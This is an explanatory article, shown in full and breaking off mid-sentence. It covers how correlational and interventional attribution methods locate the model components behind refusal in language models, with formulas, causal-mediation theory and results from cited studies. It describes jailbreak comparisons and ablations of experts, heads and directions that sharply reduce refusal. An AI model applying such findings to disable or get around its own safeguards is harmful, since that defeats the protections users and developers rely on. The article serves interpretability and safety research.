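# When correlational attribution misidentifies which model components cause safe behavior

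## Model components, refusal and three kinds of causal question

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Researchers call this behavior refusal, and many try to trace it to particular parts of the network. They use attribution methods, which give each part a score that estimates how much it contributes to the behavior. Correlational scores are based on which parts are active when the model refuses, across many prompts. Interventional scores are based on whether the model still refuses after researchers change a part and rerun it. The two kinds of score can rank the same parts differently, and a part with a high correlational score may contribute little to refusal.

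### How a transformer computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It writes an answer by appending its prediction and repeating the process. Most current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the design in a way that suits the study of single parts. At every token position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in, so the stream after layer $\ell$ is a running sum:

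$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the token itself, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two blocks that make up layer $k$. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it.

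The attention block has several heads that work in parallel. A head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Elhage and colleagues point out that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what information it moves. A picture of a head's attention therefore shows where its information comes from, but not what that information does once it arrives.

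The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works within a single position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP then combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. The units of an MLP are neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a single number that depends on the input, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats both heads and neurons as units that each add their own term to the stream.

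Some models replace the MLP with a mixture of experts, which consists of many parallel subnetworks (the experts) and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Running only those experts saves computation, and the router's selections provide a convenient record of which experts processed each token.

Neurons are hard to study because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used one with 12,288 latents, 40 of them active on any token, to study refusal in the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Unlike heads and neurons, which the model's designers built, latents come from training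 the autoencoder, and a different dictionary might rebuild the same activations equally well.

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can score or change by itself, such as an attention head, a neuron, an expert or a latent. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions are easy to write as separate terms, but later layers take earlier outputs as input. Removing a component therefore removes its own term and also changes the outputs of later components that depend on it.

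### Refusal and how researchers measure it

Researchers define refusal differently. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the assistant says it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. Warnings and silent changes of subject do not count, but a refusal sentence followed by the requested content does. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, instead had two judge models grade the content each reply delivered.

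The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines, as judged by another model. The best of the seven judges that *Which Words a Model Fears* compared matched the human label on 95.1% of 2,250 replies, close to the 97.9% agreement between two human annotators. Searching replies for stock phrases is less accurate. Jordan found that phrase matching gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching underestimated the rate for Anthropic's Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because that model words its refusals conversationally.

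A separate classifier, rather than the model, can also block a request. On Jordan's 7,664 test prompts, a classifier stopped Opus 5 in 794 cases, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Anthropic likewise released one underlying model in June 2026 as both Fable 5, with the full set of safeguards, and Mythos 5, with some of them lifted. Only the refusals that a model writes itself are evidence about its components.

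Even an accurate refusal rate does not show which prompts a model declines. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on biology research prompts, found that models with similar rates can have different patterns of refusal. DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Anthropic models in the comparison. Changing a component may alter which requests a model declines even if the refusal rate stays the same.

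For studies of components, researchers often want a finer scale than yes or no, and they take it from the first word of the reply. *SDialog* (2025) shows why this can work. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, the token "I", as in "I can't", has an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones no first token dominates, and the likeliest, "Here", averages 0.26. *Steering to Say No* (2026) turns the idea into a score, the log-odds of a set $R$ of refusal tokens against all others at the first step:

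$$m(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{t \in R} p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{t \notin R} p(t \mid x)}$$

A simpler version subtracts the logit of a complying first word from that of a refusing one. Both margins register shifts too small to change the reply, and neither needs a judge. Like phrase matching, though, both can mislead when a model opens with "I can't" and then answers, or refuses in words outside the set. Habibi and colleagues used the log-probability of "I can't" and report that it stayed very low even on prompts their model refused. Scores like these are better for comparing two runs of one model than for deciding whether a reply is a refusal.

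### Why the location matters

Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can weaken refusal, and a developer who knew which components produce refusal could hold them fixed. The developer could also spare those components when pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run. An operator might monitor the components during use, or repair them when refusal fails. These plans depend on models having "safety regions", sets of parameters whose modification directly influences safe behavior. However, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that the regions identified from different datasets overlap only modestly.

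The evidence needed depends on the use. A correlation may be enough for a monitor, which needs a component whose activity correlates with refusal, including on new prompts. Protecting, sparing or repairing a component makes sense only if refusal depends on it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, each requiring stronger evidence than the one below. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to research on the internal workings of language models, using refusal as their worked example.

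The lowest level is association. Let $y = 1$ when the model refuses, and let $h$ be the activations at some layer. The question is whether knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If it does, refusal is decodable from this layer, meaning that an outside classifier can predict it from the activations. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because a confounder, something earlier in the network that affects both $h$ and $y$, may explain the association. The prompt's topic is an obvious candidate, since a request about explosives will activate components that respond to chemistry and will also tend to be refused.

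Associational results can appear to show where in a model a behavior is caused. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracked the layer at which "sorry" became a model's leading prediction in 17 saved refusals. It never led before layer 22, and it led in all 17 by layer 23. The paper states that this does not identify a causal decision point. Earlier layers may have determined the refusal in a form that the readout could not detect.

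At the second level, intervention, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, lets the rest of the model run, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likens the $do$ operation to a randomized experiment. Because the researcher sets the value, the topic of the prompt no longer determines it and so cannot confound the comparison. A change in refusal shows that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, likewise note that other structures that matter for refusal may exist alongside the well-known single direction in the residual stream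 that steers models toward or away from refusal.

The third level, the counterfactual, concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a particular prompt, what change in the activations would have made the model refuse? The answer applies only to that run unless we make further assumptions. Pearl's method has three steps: infer the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual experiments include only the second step. This seems somewhat strict for claims about raw activations, because a run depends on the model's weights, the prompt and any random sampling, and a researcher can hold all of these fixed and rerun the prompt with one activation changed. The objection is stronger for claims about a concept, such as what the model would have done had it "recognized"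 the request as harmful, because it is then unclear which activations to change. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when the experiment and the counterfactual coincide as open.

Papers often make claims a level or more above what their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues used language models, with partial human checks, to grade 186 claims from 50 papers. They judged that 53.5% used wording that can imply more than the method supports, or 47% if conventional phrases are read more leniently. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because a paper reported a classifier's success as proof that the model "encodes" something. The grading models agreed with one another only moderately, and the study assessed the wording of the claims without testing whether the findings were right.

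### Intervention, ablation, necessity and sufficiency

An intervention sets a component's output to a chosen value and reruns the rest of the model. For example, a researcher copies a head's output from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one and checks whether the model still refuses. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average, or a value from another prompt. A researcher might ablate one expert and count the refusals again.

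A component is necessary for refusal if removing it makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise decline. It is sufficient if supplying its activation produces a refusal. For example, a model might decline to share a soup recipe when a latent is set to its value from a harmful prompt. Neither property implies the other. If two heads can each trigger a refusal alone, both are sufficient but neither is necessary.

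Necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), a study of decisions about medical notes, defines the necessity of a set of heads as the share of the decision margin that disappears when each head is set to its average. A value above 1 means the decision flips. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) swapped the activations of single heads between sensitive prompts and matched controls, and measured how far each swap closed or opened the gap between the model's predictions on the two. In the small model Phi-4-mini, the leading head had a necessity of 3.37% of that gap and a sufficiency of 3.31%. Yet when Frank ablated the same head and had the model generate replies, it still refused all 30 prompts. The head affected an internal measure but had no visible effect on behavior, so a claim that a head is necessary is of little use unless the outcome is specified.

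### When the two rankings agree

Suppose component $i$ has activation $a_i$. A simple correlational score is the difference between its average on refused and on answered prompts:

$$c_i = \mathbb{E}[a_i \mid \text{refused}] - \mathbb{E}[a_i \mid \text{answered}]$$

The matching interventional score is the average drop in the refusal margin when the researcher sets the component to a reference value $a_i'$:

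$$e_i = \mathbb{E}\left[m(x) - m(x \mid do(a_i := a_i'))\right]$$

The central question is when sorting components by the size of $c_i$ gives the same order as sorting them by $e_i$. When the orders match, ranking by $c_i$ saves compute, because one pass over the prompts gives $c_i$ for every component, while $e_i$ in its plain form requires a new set of runs for each.

$c_i$ may misidentify the components that cause refusal, partly because many studies compute it from harmful and harmless prompts rather than refused and answered ones. Those contrasts differ. The model that Habibi and colleagues studied refused only 62.7% of harmful prompts. They kept the 75 latents whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, and used them to predict which harmful prompts the model would refuse. The predictions were correct 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for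 always guessing the more common outcome. The latents with the largest weights mostly responded to harmful content, and nearly all of those weights favored a prediction of compliance.

Correlational attribution can also miss a component that refusal depends on. A component that writes the same vector on every prompt has a correlational score of exactly zero, yet later layers may rely on that vector to refuse. Setting the component's output to zero would reveal this dependence, but setting it to its average would change nothing because the output always equals its average.

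## How activation, attention and routing scores rank components

Correlational scores can save a lot of computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, has 48 layers of 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts. Ablating each expert in turn on 500 prompts would take about three million runs, while counting how often the router selects each expert takes only 500. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* that logging these selections adds almost no computation, since the model makes them anyway. Gradient attribution also avoids a separate run for each component, but it estimates the effect of an intervention rather than a correlation.

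Most correlational scores estimate a component's use, selectivity or decodability. Use is how active the component is, and selectivity is how much its activity differs between kinds of prompt. Decodability is how well the component's output alone predicts the kind of prompt or the reply. Researchers often infer from a high value of any of these that the component contributes to refusal.

### Mean activation and differences in means

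The simplest score is a component's average activation over a set of prompts $X$:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} a_i(x)$$

A neuron's average activation measures how much it is used, but a very active neuron may still add less to the residual stream than a quiet one if its fixed output vector is shorter. For attention heads and experts, whose outputs are vectors, researchers average the length of the output instead. This accounts for scale but ignores how later layers use the output.

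Developers who prune mixture-of-experts models rely on several scores of this kind. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) list four: how often the router selects an expert, the average length of the expert's output vector, the average weight the router gives it when selected, and the standard deviation of its activation. In their tests, none reliably predicted which experts mattered most to the model's next-token predictions.

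A difference in means removes activity that two sets of prompts have in common, such as responses to ordinary grammar. With harmful and harmless prompts in place of refused and answered ones, $c_i$ becomes

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[a_i \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[a_i \mid \text{harmless}]$$

The difference between a latent's activity on harmful and harmless prompts measures its selectivity, but researchers often treat it as a measure of the latent's role in refusal. Habibi and colleagues chose latents using a threshold of 0.1 on this difference, which gave 25 that were more active on harmful prompts and 50 that were more active on harmless ones. They warn that a latent can pass this threshold by responding to a surface pattern, such as imperative phrasing, that is more common in one set of prompts.

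The ranking also depends on how a researcher scales the difference. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. The index ranges from 0 (equal activity on every class) to 1 (activity on only one class). Suppose one neuron averages 12 on harmful prompts and 8 on harmless ones, while another averages 0.02 and 0. The first has the larger difference in means, 4 versus 0.02, but its index is 0.2 and the second's is 1, so the two formulas rank the neurons in opposite orders. Neither formula measures the neurons' effect on the model's behavior.

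### Attention to chosen tokens

At each position, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on. Let $\alpha^h_{tj}(x)$ be the weight that head $h$ places on token $j$ when it computes its output at position $t$. The head's score for a chosen set of tokens $S$ is the average share of attention they receive:

$$A_h(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{j \in S} \alpha^h_{tj}(x)\right]$$

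*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) applied this idea to models that can write out their reasoning before answering. When reasoning is switched off, the span reserved for it is empty. The researchers had observed that this span helps distinguish refusals from compliant replies, so they looked for heads that attend strongly to it on harmful prompts. They found the most influential ones mainly in the lower layers.

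$A_h(S)$ measures how heavily a head weights a source of information. A head can place nearly all its weight on a token and still have very little effect if the vector it copies from that token is close to zero, yet researchers treat $A_h(S)$ as a measure of how much the head's output promotes refusal.

In a check of the selection, ablating the chosen heads lowered refusal more than ablating random ones. This supports the choice of heads as a group, but it does not show that the heads with the most attention have the largest effects. The plotted results are scores from a linear probe, so the test's outcome measure was itself correlational.

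### Linear probes and separation

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used one to predict refusal from the activation vector $h$ at a token:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Trained on 256 examples, the probe averaged above 95% accuracy on prompts it had not seen.

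Probe accuracy measures how well a probe can decode information, but researchers often take it as evidence that the model uses that information. Here it is also unclear which information the probe found. The refusals came from a set of harmful requests and the other replies from ordinary conversations, so a probe that detected only harmful topics could have been just as accurate. The paper's main finding is some evidence against this explanation. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's output stayed high through most of the reasoning and then fell sharply at the last few tokens, although the topic had not changed. Well-aligned models showed little or no fall at that point.

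Yin and colleagues also used the probe to score single heads. They took the vector $\Delta h_i$ that head $i$ alone writes into the residual stream and computed

$$s_i = w^\top \Delta h_i + b$$

They introduce this score as a way to assess each head's "causal impact", but it measures how closely a head's output aligns with a direction that predicts refusal, and calculating it doesn't involve changing the model. The weights $w$ come from activations in the last layer, while many of the heads are in earlier layers, whose outputs later layers will transform. The causal evidence came from a later step, in which ablating a small number of heads with negative scores made the models more likely to refuse.

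Cohen's $d$ is a related measure that needs no training. It expresses the distance between two group averages in units of their typical spread $s$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

For a single component, $d$ is the standardized difference in means. Computing it for a whole layer requires choosing a direction to measure along, usually the line joining the average harmful activation to the average harmless one. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 2.4 means a simple cutoff sorts about 88% of prompts correctly. Researchers sometimes assume that the layer where $d$ peaks determines whether the model refuses.

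### Routing frequency

In a mixture-of-experts model, the natural measure of use is the share of tokens that the router sends to an expert. SteerMoE, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, compares this share between two sets of text:

$$p_i^{(1)} = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}}, \qquad p_i^{(2)} = \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}, \qquad \Delta_i = p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}$$

$A_i$ is the number of tokens that activate expert $i$, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. The researchers rank experts by the size of $\Delta_i$, which they call the risk difference. They prefer it to a ratio because ratios are unstable when counts are small. For example, an expert that goes from 1 activation to 50 has a huge ratio that may be noise. But an expert that is active on only a few tokens can never have a large risk difference, even if refusal depends on what it does on those tokens.

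SteerMoE pairs each harmful question with two replies, a stock refusal and an unsafe answer, and counts expert activations only on the reply tokens. Unlike a comparison of harmful and harmless prompts, this design holds the question's topic constant, but the wording of the replies still differs. In Qwen3, the token "Sorry" alone activates 45 of the 50 experts most associated with safe replies. The researchers also supplied both replies, so the model was processing a refusal it had not generated. An expert that responds to "Sorry" may help continue an apology without contributing to the decision to refuse. Changing the routing of high-scoring experts did alter how often models gave safe replies, so some of them evidently matter, but the ranking cannot separate those from experts that only process the language of refusal.

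*SAFEx* (2025) compares plain harmful requests with jailbroken versions of the same requests. It estimates each expert's routing frequency on several random samples of prompts, lists the $N$ most frequent experts in each sample, and keeps those that appear on every list. This gives one stable set for plain requests and one for jailbroken ones, from which SAFEx forms two groups:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{id}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{plain}} \cap \mathcal{E}_{\text{jailbroken}}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{ctrl}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{plain}} \setminus \mathcal{E}_{\text{jailbroken}}$$

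The paper interprets experts in both sets as detectors of harmful content, and experts found only in the plain set as controlling refusal. The reasoning is that a successful jailbreak stops the refusal but leaves the harmful content in place, so the experts that drop out were probably producing the refusal.

An expert can end up in the control group for several other reasons. A jailbreak changes the wording and format of a request, and routing may respond to those changes. SAFEx reports that routing on benign prompts resembles routing on plain harmful ones, but it does not exclude the experts that are frequent on benign prompts, so an expert that handles ordinary requests of any kind could qualify. An expert also counts as a control expert if it ranks just inside the top $N$ on plain requests and just outside it on jailbroken ones, however similar its two frequencies are. Repeated sampling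 protects against accidents in the choice of prompts, but not against a confounder such as format, which would be present in every sample.

SAFEx supports its two labels with different kinds of evidence. For the detection group, the researchers trained probes on each expert's output. These probes distinguished harmful from benign prompts better than probes on five randomly chosen experts nearby, which shows that the distinction can be decoded from the detection experts' outputs. The evidence for the control group comes from an intervention. Disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate from 93.6% to 71.6%.

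Unlike the scores for neurons and heads, the routing scores $\Delta_i$ within a layer must add up to zero, because the router selects a fixed number of experts for every token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it selects 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, so their average frequency is 6.25% on any text. If harmful prompts make the router select one expert less often, it must select others more often. Those others then score as selective for harmful prompts, even if the only meaningful change was that the first expert was selected less.

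### Co-activation clusters

The scores so far treat components one at a time. Co-activation methods look for components that are active together, typically by computing the correlation between each pair over many prompts,

$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}(a_i, a_j),$$

and then using a clustering algorithm to group components with high correlations. For experts, a researcher can count how often the router selects both for the same token. If a cluster is more active on harmful prompts, it is natural to describe it as a safety circuit, meaning a set of components that work together to produce refusal.

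Clustering measures how often components are used together. Two latents, one that responds to chemical names and one that responds to requests for instructions, will be active together on many dangerous prompts even if neither affects the other and only one affects refusal. Clustering can also separate components that do the same job. If two experts are interchangeable, routing one token to both adds little, so their co-activation may be low. Fayyaz and colleagues note that the developers of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, found minimal overlap between the experts selected for the same token and took this as a sign of low redundancy. Low overlap seems equally compatible with experts that substitute for one another. Ablating the experts separately and then together would help distinguish the two cases.

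### Early tests of selectivity, attention and saliency

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested several scores of this kind, mostly on image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues set the activity of single units to zero and compared the resulting damage with each unit's selectivity index. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

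Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong outcome to measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger loss on the worst-affected class. Similarly, a component selective for one kind of harm could matter a lot for refusing requests of that kind and barely affect the overall refusal rate. A weak correlation between a score and an intervention's effect may therefore mean that the researcher averaged over too many kinds of prompt.

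Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that removing single units is a limited test, because other units may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. They instead trained networks with an added penalty on selectivity. One network lost more than half of its average selectivity with no change in accuracy, and another became over 2 percentage points more accurate. Rewarding selectivity made networks less accurate. These results are strong evidence that a network can classify images well without highly selective units. They are weaker evidence about which units matter in a network that has already learned to rely on some, which is the kind of network researchers work with when they study refusal in a finished model.

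Jain and Wallace ran a similar test of attention in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). If attention weights explain a prediction, removing the words with the most weight should change the output most, and moving the weights to other words should change it too. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), attention had no consistent correlation with the effect of removing words or with gradient-based importance, and many quite different patterns of attention gave similar outputs. These results undermine the general assumption that heavy attention implies a large effect. However, the experiments scored input words in text models, several of which used an older form of attention than transformers do, and they did not directly test whether a head that attends to a chosen token matters for refusal.

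A third test concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, which should change any map that reflects what the network has learned. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the two failing methods as essentially edge detectors, which trace the outlines in an image regardless of what the network has learned.

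*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images, and that guided backpropagation passes when each image contains several objects and only one of them determines the label. The test is still useful, and it would apply equally well to component scores. Even in a language model with random weights, some neurons would have different average activations on harmful and harmless prompts because the prompts contain different words. A difference in means is informative about what a trained model has learned only to the extent that it exceeds the difference in a random model.

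### Separation and intervention across layers

Habibi and colleagues provide a recent comparison for refusal. To decide which layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to study, they computed the direction between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at each layer and used Cohen's $d$ to measure how well it separated the two kinds of prompt. They then intervened on the direction at the most promising layers, using 16 harmful and 16 harmless held-out prompts. The table shows their reported rates as counts. Its last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how much the intervention changed the model's normal predictions.

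| Layer | Cohen's $d$ | Harmful prompts still refused with the direction removed | Harmless prompts refused with the direction added | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.49 | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 0.1425 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.0504 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0.0787 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0.0525 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 0.0377 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 0.0319 |
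| 4 | 2.31 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0.1148 |
| 11 | 2.27 | 3 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.0440 |

Layer 7 best separates harmful from harmless prompts, but the model still refused more than half of the harmful prompts after the researchers removed the direction at that layer. Layer 10 ranks only fifth by separation, but removing the direction there eliminated refusal, and adding it produced refusal on nearly every harmless prompt. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the separation at layer 7 reflects something that correlates with harmfulness, and that layer 10 is closer to the point that determines whether the model refuses. They also say layer 10 has the lowest KL divergence of the candidates, although layer 5's is slightly lower.

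The difference in $d$ between layers 7 and 10 is small. Under the bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to less than one percentage point of classification accuracy, and a different sample of prompts might reverse it. A more robust finding is that $d$ hardly varies across these eight layers, while the effects of intervening vary greatly. With 16 prompts per test, a difference of one or two refusals means little, but the gap between 0 and 13 is hard to attribute to chance. It is unclear why adding the direction at layer 8 produced no refusals when it worked well at the layers on either side. The strength of the intervention may have suited some layers better than others.

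Habibi and colleagues used Cohen's $d$, which takes little compute, to find candidate layers, then chose among them using the results of interventions. If they had simply chosen the layer with the highest $d$, they would have trained their sparse autoencoder at layer 7.

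## What mediation theory measures and when correlation gives a different ranking

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, it can estimate how much of smoking's effect on heart attacks comes from higher blood pressure. For refusal, the cause is a harmful prompt, the intermediate variable is a component's activation, and the outcome is the refusal margin. The theory can help explain cases such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the layer that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was not the layer where interventions had the largest effect. In a simple model of refusal, the correlational and causal scores both have short formulas, and comparing the formulas shows which properties of a component make its two ranks differ.

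### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease, so the drug can influence recovery both directly and through aspirin. Let $x$ mean that a patient receives the drug and $x^*$ that the patient does not. $Y_x$ is the outcome the patient would have under $x$, and $M_x$ is the amount of aspirin the patient would take under $x$. Averaging over patients gives three effects, called total, natural direct and natural indirect:

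$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_x - Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,M_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,M_x} - Y_{x^*}]$$

The direct effect compares no treatment with a situation in which patients receive the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The indirect effect compares no treatment with a situation in which patients don't receive the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have with it. Both definitions use nested counterfactuals, because they put the aspirin intake from one hypothetical situation into another. Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, in which everyone takes the same dose of aspirin. There is no controlled indirect effect, because fixing the aspirin dose can't stop the drug from acting directly.

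Natural effects are hard to measure in people because a researcher can't leave a patient untreated and, at the same time, observe how much aspirin that patient would take if treated. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomizing the drug is not enough to separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient receives the drug and a placebo at different times. They also showed that the most common workaround, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can give biased answers. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, add that without further assumptions the natural direct effect does not correspond to any randomized experiment on the three variables.

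Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and recovers only with both the drug and aspirin. The total effect is 1 (recovery instead of no recovery). The natural direct effect is 0, because the drug fails without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is 0, because aspirin fails without the drug. Pearl proved a relation that holds in every case:

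$$\mathrm{TE}(x^* \to x) = \mathrm{NIE}(x^* \to x) - \mathrm{NDE}(x \to x^*)$$

The last term is the direct effect of withdrawing the drug while the patient keeps taking the same amount of aspirin. Here it is −1, so the total is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the formula reduces to total effect = direct effect + indirect effect.

Two reasonable interventions can disagree about how much a component contributes to refusal. The interventional score $e_i$ starts from a harmful prompt and sets the component to a reference value. If that value comes from a harmless prompt, $e_i$ equals the total effect minus the natural direct effect, and it measures how necessary the component is for refusal. The natural indirect effect starts from the harmless prompt and supplies the component's activation from the harmful one, so it measures sufficiency.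 If a model refuses only when two components are active together, removing either one prevents refusal, but supplying either one alone does nothing. If the components are redundant, so that either one is enough to cause refusal, removing one has no effect, but supplying one makes the model refuse.

### Mediation in a neural network

A researcher can run a network on the same prompt many times with any activation set to any value, so the experiment that is impossible with patients takes only a few runs. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

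In one example, the model continues the sentence "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. The researchers then replace "nurse" with "man", and the ratio becomes 13.1. They express effects relative to the starting ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they record its activation at the word "man", run the "nurse" sentence again with the neuron set to that activation, and compute the new ratio $y$:

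$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1\right]$$

For the direct effect they do the reverse, running the "man" sentence with the neuron held at its value for "nurse".

Vig and colleagues found that changing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them. To test attention heads, they took sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, changed "she" to "he", and intervened on the attention weights. Changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The pattern across heads was absent in a network with random weights, so training produced it.

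The effects of heads were close to linear, since their separate effects added up to nearly the same total as changing all heads at once, with gaps between 0.7% and 11.3% depending on the model. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together. The researchers interpret this as synergy between neurons, but part of the gap may come from their use of a ratio. If two neurons each multiply the ratio by 10, each has an effect of 9 alone, but together they have an effect of 99. The refusal margin is less prone to this problem because it is a logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition.

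A large indirect effect also does not show that a component is specialized for the behavior. In GPT-2, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and information about the changed word must pass through these before it reaches later layers. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes more than a stereotype, because "man" is male by definition. The neurons that respond to this edit transmit information about gender, and some of them may do so equally in sentences that involve no bias.

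### A linear model of harm and topic

To see how a correlational ranking goes wrong, suppose that every prompt has two properties. $H$ is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is not. $T$ measures how much the prompt is about some sensitive topic, such as chemistry. Component $i$ has activation $M_i$, and $Y$ is the refusal margin:

$$M_i = a_i H + t_i T$$

$$Y = cH + \sum_i b_i M_i$$

The coefficient $a_i$ is the component's response to harm, and $t_i$ is its response to the topic. Its downstream influence, $b_i$, is the amount that each unit of its activation adds to the refusal margin. The term $cH$ is the part of harm's effect that does not pass through any of the listed components. For simplicity, we assume that the components do not feed into one another, though in a real network many do.

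Harmful prompts in a typical dataset are more often about sensitive topics. Let $d$ be the average difference in $T$ between harmful and harmless prompts. The difference in mean activation is then

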